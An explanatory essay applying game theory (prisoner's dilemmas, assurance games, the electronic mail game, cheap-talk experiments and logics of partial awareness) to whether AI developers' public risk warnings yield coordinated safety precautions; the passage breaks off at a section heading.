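# Whether public acknowledgement of AI risks produces coordinated precautions among developers

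## What acknowledging a risk is, and what coordination needs

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, leaders of these companies have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. A public acknowledgement of AI risk is a statement of this kind, in which a developer or its leaders publicly admit that AI poses a serious risk. A coordinated precaution is a safety measure that several developers take because the others take it too. Acknowledgement can fail to produce coordination even when rivals sincerely fear the same disaster and so share an interest in avoiding it. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have studied similar situations for decades, mostly arms races and other human conflicts, and have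 identified several ways this can happen.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of them proposed to stop building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose essay the others were endorsing, wanted capabilities to grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but wrote that this did not mean halting training (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In theory, the companies could slow down whenever they liked (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). But the AI company employees who petitioned for a slowdown that July wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

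### What a statement can acknowledge, and what can follow

A developer that calls AI dangerous may be acknowledging that a risk exists, saying how large it is, identifying which precaution would reduce it, or committing to take that precaution.

The executives who signed the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 agreed that a risk exists and deserves priority. They gave no probability, and industry leaders' estimates elsewhere vary. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, collects some of them. Amodei and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks it is non-zero and probably non-negligible. All of these views are compatible with the statement, but they can justify opposite decisions about whether to build. Let *W* be the value of winning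 the race, *D* the harm from a disaster, and *p* the chance of disaster. A side that builds while its rival abstains can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, and if it abstains too, it can expect zero. Building against an abstaining rival is therefore no longer worthwhile once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 per cent. If disaster is 99 times as bad, it is 1 per cent.

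People who agree on the size of a danger may also disagree about the remedy. Amodei proposed that each company give outside assessors employee-like access, and that the companies agree on limits to the rate of progress. Berkowitz wondered whether the other executives meant the same thing by oversight, or by "slow". And someone can name the right remedy without committing to apply it. Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit the assessors whatever its rivals did, but left the limits on pace to the industry acting together. The promise about assessors helps a rival predict what Anthropic will do next more than warnings do, because it concerns Anthropic's own conduct.

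After publicly acknowledging a risk, developers may take similar steps separately, make a joint promise, or adopt a joint measure that changes what they do. Suppose two developers both test new models for help with making biological weapons, each because its lawyers insist. Neither would stop if the other did, so they have not coordinated, though the tests may still be very useful. A joint promise is easy to observe because the firms publish it, but it may not change any training schedule. In a joint measure, two firms might each wait three months before training a stronger model, on the understanding that both wait, and either would stop waiting if the other did. This dependence is what makes a precaution coordinated, but it is hard to judge from outside because it concerns what a firm would do in circumstances that have not occurred.

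### Mutual and common knowledge

A public statement can show people what others know, even when they already know its content themselves. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with students who arrive for a class, each already knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. Then one of them says aloud that the instructor told him so. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, and knows that they know that too.

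Chief executives who worried about AI only in private would be like the silent students, since each could think the others were reckless. A public acknowledgement prevents this, at least if the listeners believe it. But it only makes the danger common knowledge, and doesn't settle what the developers will do about it. Likewise, once the students all know that the instructor will be late, they could still either wait or go home.

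### Two firms and a choice

A simple game shows how much acknowledging a risk changes. Two firms each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. The payoffs are made up to keep the arithmetic simple and don't measure anything in the real industry. If both firms hold back, each gets 4. If one races and the other holds back, the one that races gets 6 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 3.

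Racing brings a firm 6 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if its rival races. Because racing is better either way (in game theory, it "dominates"), both firms race and end up with 3 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard test, which is that racing alone must beat mutual restraint, mutual restraint must beat mutual racing, and mutual racing must beat holding back alone. Here, the payoffs are 6 > 4 > 3 > 0. Trust doesn't help in such a game, because a firm that is certain its rival will hold back still gains 2 by racing.

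Now suppose both firms accept that racing carries an expected loss of 2.5, such as a 5 per cent chance of a disaster with a loss of 50. The result depends on who bears the loss, and the table shows one firm's payoff under each assumption about who does.

| The firm | Its rival | No loss counted | Loss falls only on a firm that races | Any racing harms both firms equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
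| holds back | races | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| races | holds back | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| races | races | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Against a rival that holds back, restraint now wins, 4 to 3.5. Against a rival that races, racing still wins. The firm therefore has to ask how likely the rival is to hold back. Call that probability *q*. If the loss falls only on a firm that races, the expected payoffs are:

- Holding back: 4*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 4*q*
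- Racing: 3.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 0.5

Holding back is at least as good when 4*q* ≥ 3*q* + 0.5, that is, when *q* is at least 1/2. If any racing harms both firms equally, the payoff from racing stays the same and the payoff from holding back gets worse:

- Holding back: 4*q* − 2.5(1 − *q*) = 6.5*q* − 2.5
- Racing: 3.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 0.5

Holding back now requires 3.5*q* ≥ 3, so *q* must be at least 6/7, or about 86 per cent. A firm that is 85 per cent sure its rival will hold back should still race, because racing has a slightly higher expected payoff (3.05 against 3.025).

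The danger is equally large in both versions, but the shared version requires more trust because a firm cannot keep itself safe by holding back. If its rival races, the cautious firm suffers the loss anyway and also gives up its share of the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models the private version, in which the risk falls on the player who develops unsafely. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the shared version, in which both players suffer the same loss as soon as either accelerates. A lawsuit or a ruined reputation fits the private version fairly well, while extinction, the risk the executives acknowledged in 2023, fits the shared one.

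In both versions, the acknowledged loss turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma), in which each firm does best to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. The game has two equilibria, outcomes that neither firm can improve on by changing course alone. Both firms hold back in one and race in the other. The racing equilibrium is as stable as it was before anyone acknowledged the risk.

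### How much trust, and where it could come from

The larger the expected loss, *L*, the less confident a firm must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. How much less depends on who bears the loss. When *L* is below 2, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma in either version. If only a racing firm bears the loss, the required probability that the rival holds back is 3 − *L*. This reaches zero at a loss of 3, and above that a sensible firm holds back whatever its rival does. If both firms bear the loss, the required probability is 3/(*L* + 1), which falls to 1/2 at a loss of 5 and 1/10 at a loss of 29. It never reaches zero, so however large the shared loss, restraint is not the better choice for a firm that is sure its rival will race. Abraham and colleagues find the same in all the games they analyse, and conclude that cooperation needs ways to establish common knowledge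 and to verify what each side is doing.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about how much trust is required. They argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is an assurance game, and that verification could be far from perfect and still sustain restraint, because mutual restraint is worth so much more than mutual racing. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for restraint, 1 each for racing, and, when only one side races, 2 for the racer and 0 for the other. (The printed table reverses the last two, which contradicts their text and would not produce an assurance game.) With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 1/9 chance that the other will. The gap between 1/9 and 6/7 comes entirely from the payoffs, which are invented in both cases. How much trust rivals need therefore depends on how bad they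 think racing is compared with losing, and the companies' leaders have not agreed on that.

A public statement can supply some of the missing confidence in two ways. The first is by creating common knowledge. Suppose both firms accept the loss of 2.5 but each believes that the other does not. Each then expects its rival to race, because racing dominates in the original game, so each puts *q* near zero and races too. Open acknowledgement corrects this mistake. Each firm then knows that the other would hold back if it were confident enough, but not whether it is that confident.

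The other way is through a promise. Katzke and Futerman count a public commitment to cooperate as a weak commitment device, in that whoever breaks it loses credibility. If breaking a promise to hold back lowers a firm's payoff by 1 in the shared-loss game, racing brings 3*q* − 0.5, and the required probability drops from 6/7 to 4/7. A penalty of more than 3 would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races. A warning without a promise carries no such penalty. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival. Companies have less at stake, so concern for their reputation may constrain them more, but only if others can see them break a promise. Verification makes broken promises visible, and it also helps more directly, because a firm that can watch its rival no longer has to guess *q*.

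This fits an older conclusion about people. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed experiments on social dilemmas and named knowledge, morality and trust as the ingredients of cooperation. Acknowledging a danger adds to knowledge.

### Telling the two games apart

Sources disagree about whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Axios called their position the classic prisoner's dilemma, while *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that it is a stag hunt by the leaders' own estimates of the danger. Both could be right about different precautions. Cobben and colleagues match races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. When they had a language model sort 604 AI risks that involve several actors, the average risk fitted about three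 different games. They had told the model to be inclusive, so the figure doesn't measure the real world, but it suggests that a description of a danger is seldom enough to determine which game the parties are in.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add that the outcome depends on the loss the players perceive. In their model of two states, a large enough perceived loss from losing control changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither player can leave the race, to one they call "Trust", where coordination is the remaining barrier. They cite the extinction statement, opinion polls and government summits as signs that the perceived loss is growing. That is plausible, but *L* in the model is the loss an executive acts on, which may differ from what the executive was willing to say by signing. If it does, the firm may still be in the prisoner's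 dilemma after signing.

When two firms warn of disaster and then race, an observer cannot tell whether they do not believe in the danger enough to change course or believe in it fully but distrust each other. Firms held back only by distrust are in a stag hunt, and better verification could be enough for them. Firms that do not believe enough in the danger are in a prisoner's dilemma and need something that changes their payoffs, such as a penalty. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not the reverse. A penalty large enough to deter a firm that never believed its own warning would also reassure a rival that believes in the danger but distrusts that firm.

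## Why a message that reaches everyone may not change what they do

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, argued that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation, and that cooperation can suffer when people mistakenly believe others don't share the concern. They wanted people to correct such mistakes in public.

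They also listed five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate, meaning to maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety. High trust is confidence that the others will cooperate. Shared upside means that everyone gains a lot if all cooperate, and shared downside means that everyone loses a lot if nobody does. Low exposure means that a company loses little by cooperating alone, and low advantage means that it gains little by exploiting others who cooperate.

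All five fit into one condition. Let *a* be a firm's payoff when both firms hold back, *b* when it holds back alone, *c* when it races alone and *d* when both race. If *a* exceeds *c* and *d* exceeds *b*, as in any assurance game, the firm should hold back when its confidence *q* that the rival will do so satisfies

*q* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)]

With the payoffs in the two-firm example, the right-hand side is 1/2 if racing harms only the firm that races, and 6/7 if any racing harms both firms. Trust is the left-hand side, *q*. The other four factors all lower the right-hand side, and so does a warning if people believe it. Whether a warning also raises *q* depends on how the message reaches people and whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them.

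### Two generals and a messenger

Computer scientists encountered the first of these difficulties when they tried to coordinate machines over unreliable connections. Jim Gray formalised it in 1978 as the coordinated attack problem. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. If both attack at once they win, and if one attacks alone he loses, so neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn", and the message arrives. He doesn't know that it arrived, so he won't attack until he hears back. The second general sends a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it arrived, and he knows that the first won't attack without it.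 He needs a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no number of messages is enough for two generals to coordinate an attack if any message can be lost. Suppose some plan worked, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it could. That number can't be zero, because the second general would not know there was a plan. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore have worked with one fewer delivery, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

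Each message delivered between the generals adds one level of knowledge (he knows, I know that he knows), and a coordinated attack requires every level, which is called common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that when any message might fail to arrive, communication cannot make anything common knowledge unless it would have become so without communication. The generals therefore do not attack, even if every message arrives.

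Two developers are in an easier position because they don't have to start holding back at the same instant. Halpern and Moses show that weaker forms of common knowledge, which are often attainable, correspond to actions that only have to happen within some fixed time of each other. Developers also don't need certainty. In the two-firm example, a confidence of 1/2 or 6/7 is enough. A reliable messenger and a few confirmations would seem to give them more than that.

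### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that a message that reaches everyone might not change what they do. The payoffs used here come from the two-firm example and differ from his, but the argument is the same.

Suppose the danger from racing is either slight or serious, with equal probability. If it is slight, the firms are in the original prisoner's dilemma. If it is serious, a firm that races bears an expected loss of 2.5, and each firm should hold back if it is more than 50 per cent confident that the other will. Only firm A learns which it is. If the danger is serious, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's computer, which confirms it. A's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of being lost. Each firm then sees how many messages its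 own computer has sent and chooses whether to race.

1. If A learns that the danger is slight, it races.
2. Suppose B receives nothing. Either the danger is slight (a prior probability of 50 per cent) or it is serious and A's message vanished (5 per cent), so B should think it 10 to 1 that the danger is slight. In that case A is racing and holding back would cost B 3. If the danger is serious, holding back gains B at most 0.5. B races.
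3. Suppose A knows that the danger is serious but gets no confirmation. Either its message vanished (10 per cent) or the message arrived and B's confirmation vanished (90 per cent of 10 per cent, or 9 per cent). The odds are 10 to 9 that B received nothing, and a B that received nothing races. A can therefore be at most 9/19, or about 47 per cent, confident that B will hold back. That is not enough, so A races.
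4. Suppose B received A's message and confirmed it, but heard nothing more. The odds are again 10 to 9 that B's own confirmation vanished, which would leave A without a confirmation, and racing. B races.

The same step applies to every later confirmation. After twenty of them, both firms know that the danger is serious, know that the other knows it, and so on through many levels, and both still race. More reliable equipment doesn't change this. If each message fails with probability *ε*, a firm that hears nothing more should assign a probability of 1/(2 − *ε*) to its own last message having failed, which is above one half for any *ε* greater than zero. The reply could have failed only if the firm's own message had arrived, so the firm's own message is always more likely to be the one that failed.

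This argument holds only if a firm demands at least even odds of restraint by the other before holding back. It is stronger in the shared-loss game, where the firm demands a 6/7 chance. But with the payoffs Katzke and Futerman used for the United States and China, a 1/9 chance was enough. With those payoffs, A could hold back without waiting for confirmation, because 47 per cent is well above that threshold. The damage done by unreliable messages therefore depends on how much a firm loses by being cautious alone.

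*Faulty Communication* finds that the failure in the automatic e-mail game also occurs with more realistic timing, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. A series of open meetings, each with a different developer missing, could leave an industry in much the same position as the two firms.

### One announcement to everyone

A public announcement avoids the problem because nobody has to confirm it. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about muddy children. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that Bob knows. Their father now says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both say no. If Alice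 were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so Alice now knows that she is muddy, and Bob works out the same about himself. When the father asks again, both say yes.

Like the student who spoke up about the late instructor, the father announced something everyone already knew, but without his announcement the children could have answered "no" forever. Telling each child privately would not have helped, because each child had to see the other hear it.

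A statement that several chief executives sign and publish is much more like the father's announcement than the generals' messages. But Halpern and Moses assume it is common knowledge that the children take in whatever their father says in public, and a developer can't be as sure that its rivals' leaders read a statement or took it seriously.

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) allows for this doubt by replacing knowledge with belief of at least a given strength. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least *p*, everyone assigns a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on. When *p* is 1, this amounts to ordinary common knowledge.

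An outside body could instead learn that the danger is serious and send the same warning to both firms at once, without asking for confirmations. If each copy has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, a firm that receives the warning knows that the danger is serious and is 90 per cent confident that its rival received it too. If each firm expects the other to hold back on receiving the warning, 90 per cent is enough to justify holding back in both versions of the game, since the higher threshold is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. If each copy had a 20 per cent chance of failing, the firm would be 80 per cent confident. It should then hold back if the loss falls only on a firm that races, but not if any racing harms both.

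*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion with a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. The players can coordinate with only mutual knowledge if messages fail rarely enough given their payoffs. How the messages travel matters more than how many levels of knowledge the players reach. Twenty confirmations give the firms twenty levels of knowledge, but their confidence at the end of the chain is only 47 per cent. With the single warning, their confidence stays at 90 per cent at every level, even though neither firm is certain about the other. A developer that wants rivals to act on a danger would probably do better with one statement that nearly everyone will see than with a long private correspondence.

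Even when a warning reaches every firm, it only makes restraint possible, because a firm that expects its rival to ignore the warning should ignore it too. The obvious remedy is for the firms to say what they intend to do.

### Promises from a speaker who gains either way

Such a promise is cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and doesn't bind the speaker. In an assurance game, a firm that expects its rival to keep the promise does best to keep its own, but Aumann (1990) argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* that whether the promise needs enforcement depends on the payoffs. In his example, two players each choose a safe action or a risky one. If both take the risk, each gets 9, and if both play safe, each gets 7. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8.

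A player who intends to play safe gets 8 if the other takes the risk and 7 if the other doesn't, and so wants the other to take it. A player who intends to take the risk wants this even more strongly. Either kind of player would therefore promise to take the risk. Aumann concluded that an agreement to do so "conveys no information about what the players will do".

The two-firm example meets his condition. In both versions, a firm that plans to race gets 3.5 if its rival holds back and 0.5 if the rival races too, so it gains 3 by persuading the rival to hold back. A firm that plans to hold back gains 4 from the same persuasion in one version and 6.5 in the other. Both kinds of firm gain, so honest and dishonest firms would make the same promise. A warning without a promise has the same weakness, since a firm that plans to race also benefits if its warning frightens a rival into slowing down.

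Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, recounts a reply by the economist Joseph Farrell, who thought the answer depends on when the speaker decides what to do. If a firm has already decided to race, its rival has no reason to believe its promise, as Aumann said. But a firm that speaks first and decides afterwards may expect its rival to believe it, and will then do better by keeping its word, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3.5. In theory, either outcome is possible, depending on what people expect of each other, so economists ran laboratory experiments to test the question.

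### What people do when they can talk

The table gives the share of pairs in which both players took the risk, which is the outcome that is best for both.

| Experiment | Does a player who plays safe gain if the other takes the risk? | Who could send a message | Both took the risk, no messages | Both took the risk, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games* | No | One player | 0% | 53% |
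| The same game | No | Both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* | No | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| The same experimenters, altered payoffs | Yes | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, three games combined | Yes | One player | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, message sent after choosing | Yes | One player | 13% | 38% |

Cooper and colleagues had people play 22 rounds, and the results cover the last 11. Playing safe always earned 800 points. Taking the risk earned 1,000 if both players did it and nothing otherwise. Messages helped a great deal, especially when both players could send them. But a player who chose the safe option gained nothing by misleading their partner, because their score didn't depend on the partner's choice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about Aumann's objection, or about rivals who profit from each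 other's caution.

Clark and colleagues tested the objection with 160 volunteers in Manchester, who played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. Half played Cooper's game. The others played a version in which someone who played safe got 900 points if the opponent took the risk and 700 if not. Without messages, people behaved much the same in both games. With messages, they made nearly the same promises in both, but of the players who said they would take the risk, 87 per cent did so in Cooper's game and only 45 per cent in the altered one. In the altered game, messages also raised the share of pairs in which only one player took the risk from 27 to 47 per cent, so more people ended up with nothing.

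Charness found almost the opposite in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked on a form which action they intended to take, and then both players chose. All three sets of payoffs met Aumann's condition, yet players who said they would take the risk did so about 94 per cent of the time. In one of the three games, taking the risk requires the same confidence as in the shared-loss example, 6/7. (Charness gives 5/6, but the printed payoffs imply 6/7.) Messages in that game raised the share of pairs in which both players took the risk from 13 to 88 per cent.

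The payoffs can't explain the difference between Manchester and Barcelona, because Charness also tried the altered Manchester game, and both players took the risk in 84 per cent of pairs. Charness suggests three possible explanations without choosing between them: two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, people may trust a written form more than a computer message, or the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other. Talk can evidently help despite Aumann's argument, but the same promise can produce very different results among different people. These experiments used students, and nobody has run them on chief executives.

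Two of Charness's other results seem more relevant to AI companies. When everyone knew that the sender had chosen what to do before writing the message, the message had a much weaker effect, and the effect varied widely across the six groups. Nearly everyone ended up taking the risk in two groups, nearly everyone ended up playing safe in another two, and the last two stayed mixed. A developer that calls for restraint after buying the chips and scheduling the training run is in roughly this position, at least if its rivals know about the purchases.

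Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same written forms. The sender promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 pairings but kept the promise in only 7 of those. Both players cooperated in only 2 of the 90. Talk helped in the games where a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too. It did almost nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where that player does best by defecting. If developers don't believe in the danger strongly enough to prefer caution when others are cautious, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma, and there is little reason to expect them to keep their promises more often.

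Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested something closer to acknowledgement in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). Participants chose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they received only if the partner chose the same. The experiment varied how they learned about the payoffs. Some had only private knowledge, some had shared knowledge that a messenger had brought to both partners, and some heard the payoffs over a loudspeaker, which made them common knowledge. More people tried to work together after the loudspeaker than in the other conditions. This supports the hopeful claim of Askell and colleagues, and it suggests that people distinguish common knowledge from shared knowledge without any training in logic. But working alone paid the same whatever the partner did, as in Cooper's game, so no participant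 stood to gain from a partner's misplaced trust, whereas a developer does.

### Knowing the danger and knowing what the others will do

Laboratory experiments also show that common knowledge of a risk reveals little about anyone's intentions. Charness had the instructions read aloud to everyone, as did Clark and colleagues, so even in the sessions without messages, all the players knew that both players in a pair would do best if both took the risk, and knew that the others knew it. Yet both players took the risk in at most 16 per cent of pairs. In Barcelona, one written sentence about what a player intended to do raised this to 86 per cent.

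A public statement that AI could kill everyone is like reading out the instructions. Announcing "we will not train a larger model before March" is more like the form that Charness handed out, though the announcement might be false.

Even that comparison makes coordination among AI developers look easier than it is, since the people in these experiments chose between two actions that everybody understood. The generals know what an attack is, and each firm in the electronic mail game knows what racing is, what a serious danger would be, and that its rival means the same by both. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis simplifies in this way, treating cooperation as a yes-or-no choice and assuming that each company perfectly understands what the other does and says. In practice, they write, a company may neglect safety without intending to, and a vague agreement may leave no clear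 line between keeping it and breaking it.

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (broadly, AI that can learn effectively across many different domains) before OpenAI did. Every rival could read this promise and know that the others had read it, but still not know which projects counted as safety-conscious or how close a project had to be for the promise to apply.

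## Partial awareness: agreeing on a danger that nobody can define

A general who doesn't know whether his messenger got through can still list every possibility, and the other general would list the same ones. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers also study people who can't list every possibility because some have never occurred to them.

### Unawareness and uncertainty

Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, distinguishes lacking information about something from never having conceived of it. An uncertain person can list everything that might matter, even if she struggles to assign probabilities, while an unaware person's list is missing items and she may not realise it.

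*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wanted it. If Hart had merely been uncertain about the regulations, he could have added a clause to the building contract about who would pay if the city objected, but he couldn't do that for a problem he had never thought of.

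Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, each of which is a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if it occurs in every state she considers possible. Dekel and colleagues proved that nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything, given three conditions on what being unaware means:

- Someone who is unaware of an event doesn't know that it occurred, and doesn't know that she doesn't know.
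- Nobody knows that she is unaware of a specific event. She may suspect that she has overlooked something, but not know what.
- Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The proof also needs the standard assumption that people know whatever is true in every state. Suppose Hart is unaware of the driveway rule. Then he is also unaware of being unaware of it, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware. But nobody can know that they are unaware of a specific event, so "Hart does not know that he is unaware of the rule" is true in every state. By the standard assumption, Hart knows this, which is a contradiction. Weakening the assumption hardly helps. If people only have to know obvious truths about things they are aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains", then anyone who is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

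Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states as both the economist's descriptions of the world and the person's own. Hart's descriptions should be less complete than the economist's. They should leave out the driveway rule, so that it is neither true nor false in them.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) presents a model along these lines for several people. It has many sets of states, some described in a richer vocabulary than others, and one person can reason about what another has not thought of. Schipper illustrates it with a company worth $100 a share. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off the price, and a buyer knows of a possible innovation that would add $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility, and each knows that the other is unaware of theirs. The owner believes a share is worth $100 or $80, while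 the buyer believes it is worth $100 or $120, so both are happy to trade at $100. In ordinary models, people never make purely speculative trades like this one if it is common knowledge that they are all rational. Heifetz and colleagues show that they can if they are unaware of different things, so two parties can accept the same deal for reasons they could not have discussed.

None of this quite describes AI executives, who have certainly heard of losing control of AI. Dekel and colleagues restrict their result to people who fail entirely to foresee a possibility. They contrast a doctor fifty years earlier who has never imagined a disease like AIDS with one who has just been asked what AIDS is and knows that she doesn't know. An executive who warns about "loss of control" without being able to define it is more like the second doctor.

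### A logic for people who know the word but not the definition

Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, developed a logic for people in her position. (Joseph Halpern also co-wrote the proof about the two generals.) It has three building blocks:

- **Objects** are particular things, such as the computer on a shop's shelf.
- **Properties** are features that an object either has or lacks.
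- **Concepts** are combinations of properties, joined by "and", "or" and "not".

Halpern and Piermont use the quantum computer as their running example. They define the concept *Q*, "quantum computer", as the combination of *C*, the property of being a computer, and *QP*, some quantum property. A person who has never heard of quantum computers is unaware of *Q*, and one who knows all about them is aware of *Q*, *C* and *QP*. Someone who has read a magazine article about them may be aware of *Q* and *C* but not of *QP*. Halpern and Piermont call her partially aware, because she has the concept but not every property in its definition.

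The logic uses two operators to describe what a person can think and know. *A*ᵢ*φ* means that person *i* is aware of the sentence *φ*, which requires her to be aware of every property and concept in it. *K*ᵢ*φ* means that she knows *φ*, which requires that she is aware of *φ* and that *φ* holds in every state she considers possible. So a person cannot know a sentence that contains a property or concept she is unaware of.

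What makes the logic useful is that it also has sentences about "some property" or "every property", without a name for the property. The magazine reader can know this:

*K*ᵢ ∃*P* ∀*x* (*Q*(*x*) ⇔ *C*(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*))

She knows that there is some property *P* such that a thing is a quantum computer exactly when it is a computer and has *P*. She can't say what *P* is, but she can still reason about it. If she knows that whatever sets quantum computers apart makes them faster at factoring large numbers, she can conclude that any machine with that property will be faster at it.

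The magazine reader can also be wrong about how much she is missing. Halpern and Piermont give each state its own language, so a person can be unsure whether she already has every relevant term. A concept's definition can also vary between states. In one state a quantum computer might be a computer with *QP*, and in another a computer with a different property, *QP′*. The reader may think both are possible without being able to say how they differ.

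### Contracts that nobody can write

This becomes a practical problem when she wants to buy a machine with *QP* and has no use for one with *QP′*. If she were only uncertain which kind the shop was selling, an enforceable contract to pay only if the machine had *QP* would solve the problem. A partially aware buyer can't write that contract. If she knows that the seller understands the product, she can refuse to buy until he explains it. But if she doesn't know how much he understands, he can keep quiet, and she can't tell whether he is hiding something or is as ignorant as she is.

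Sometimes she can use another concept as a proxy. Suppose she hears of a commercial model, *T*, and learns that the *T* machines are exactly the kind she doesn't want. She can then insist on a right to return her purchase if it is a *T*, without learning what *QP* or *QP′* is.

Halpern and Piermont work through a case in which the proxy needs some care. A buyer wants a machine only if it has property *Q* (here a property, not the concept above), and the seller wants to sell in any case. Neither of them has heard of *Q*. Both know another property, *P*, and both know the term "quantum computer", but they are unsure what it means. There are three possible states:

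| State | Does the machine have *P*? | Does it have *Q*? | What "quantum computer" means | Is the machine a quantum computer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Has both *P* and *Q* | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Has both *P* and *Q* | No |
| 3 | No | No | Has neither *P* nor *Q*, and is not money | Yes |

The buyer should get the machine only in state 1. If the contract calls for a sale whenever the machine is a quantum computer, she also has to buy it in state 3, where the term means something else and the machine is useless to her. Adding the condition that the machine has *P* limits the sale to state 1. This gives the parties the contract they wanted, even though neither of them knows what property *P* is.

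They prove a general version of this result. It assumes that two parties are aware of the same things, consider finitely many states possible, and have preferences that depend only on properties and concepts they are aware of. Under these assumptions, there is some contract that both can state and will accept, and that leaves no further trade that would benefit one without hurting the other. If their preferences depend only on properties, a contract that doesn't mention concepts can do just as well.

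The condition on preferences fails when someone prefers one thing to another but cannot name any difference between them. Halpern and Piermont think this is common, and give the example of people who buy a cryptocurrency because they see others buying it and assume those buyers have a reason.

The requirement that both parties be aware of the same things matters more for AI companies. In another of their examples, a man and a woman each own an object and consider swapping. He wants to keep his only if it has property *P*, and she wants to keep hers only if it has property *Q*. Either his has *P*, or hers has *Q*, or neither does, and both want to swap only in the last case. But he has never thought of *Q*, and she has never thought of *P*, so neither can propose the contract they need, which is "swap if his lacks *P* and hers lacks *Q*".

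### Two firms and "dangerous self-improvement"

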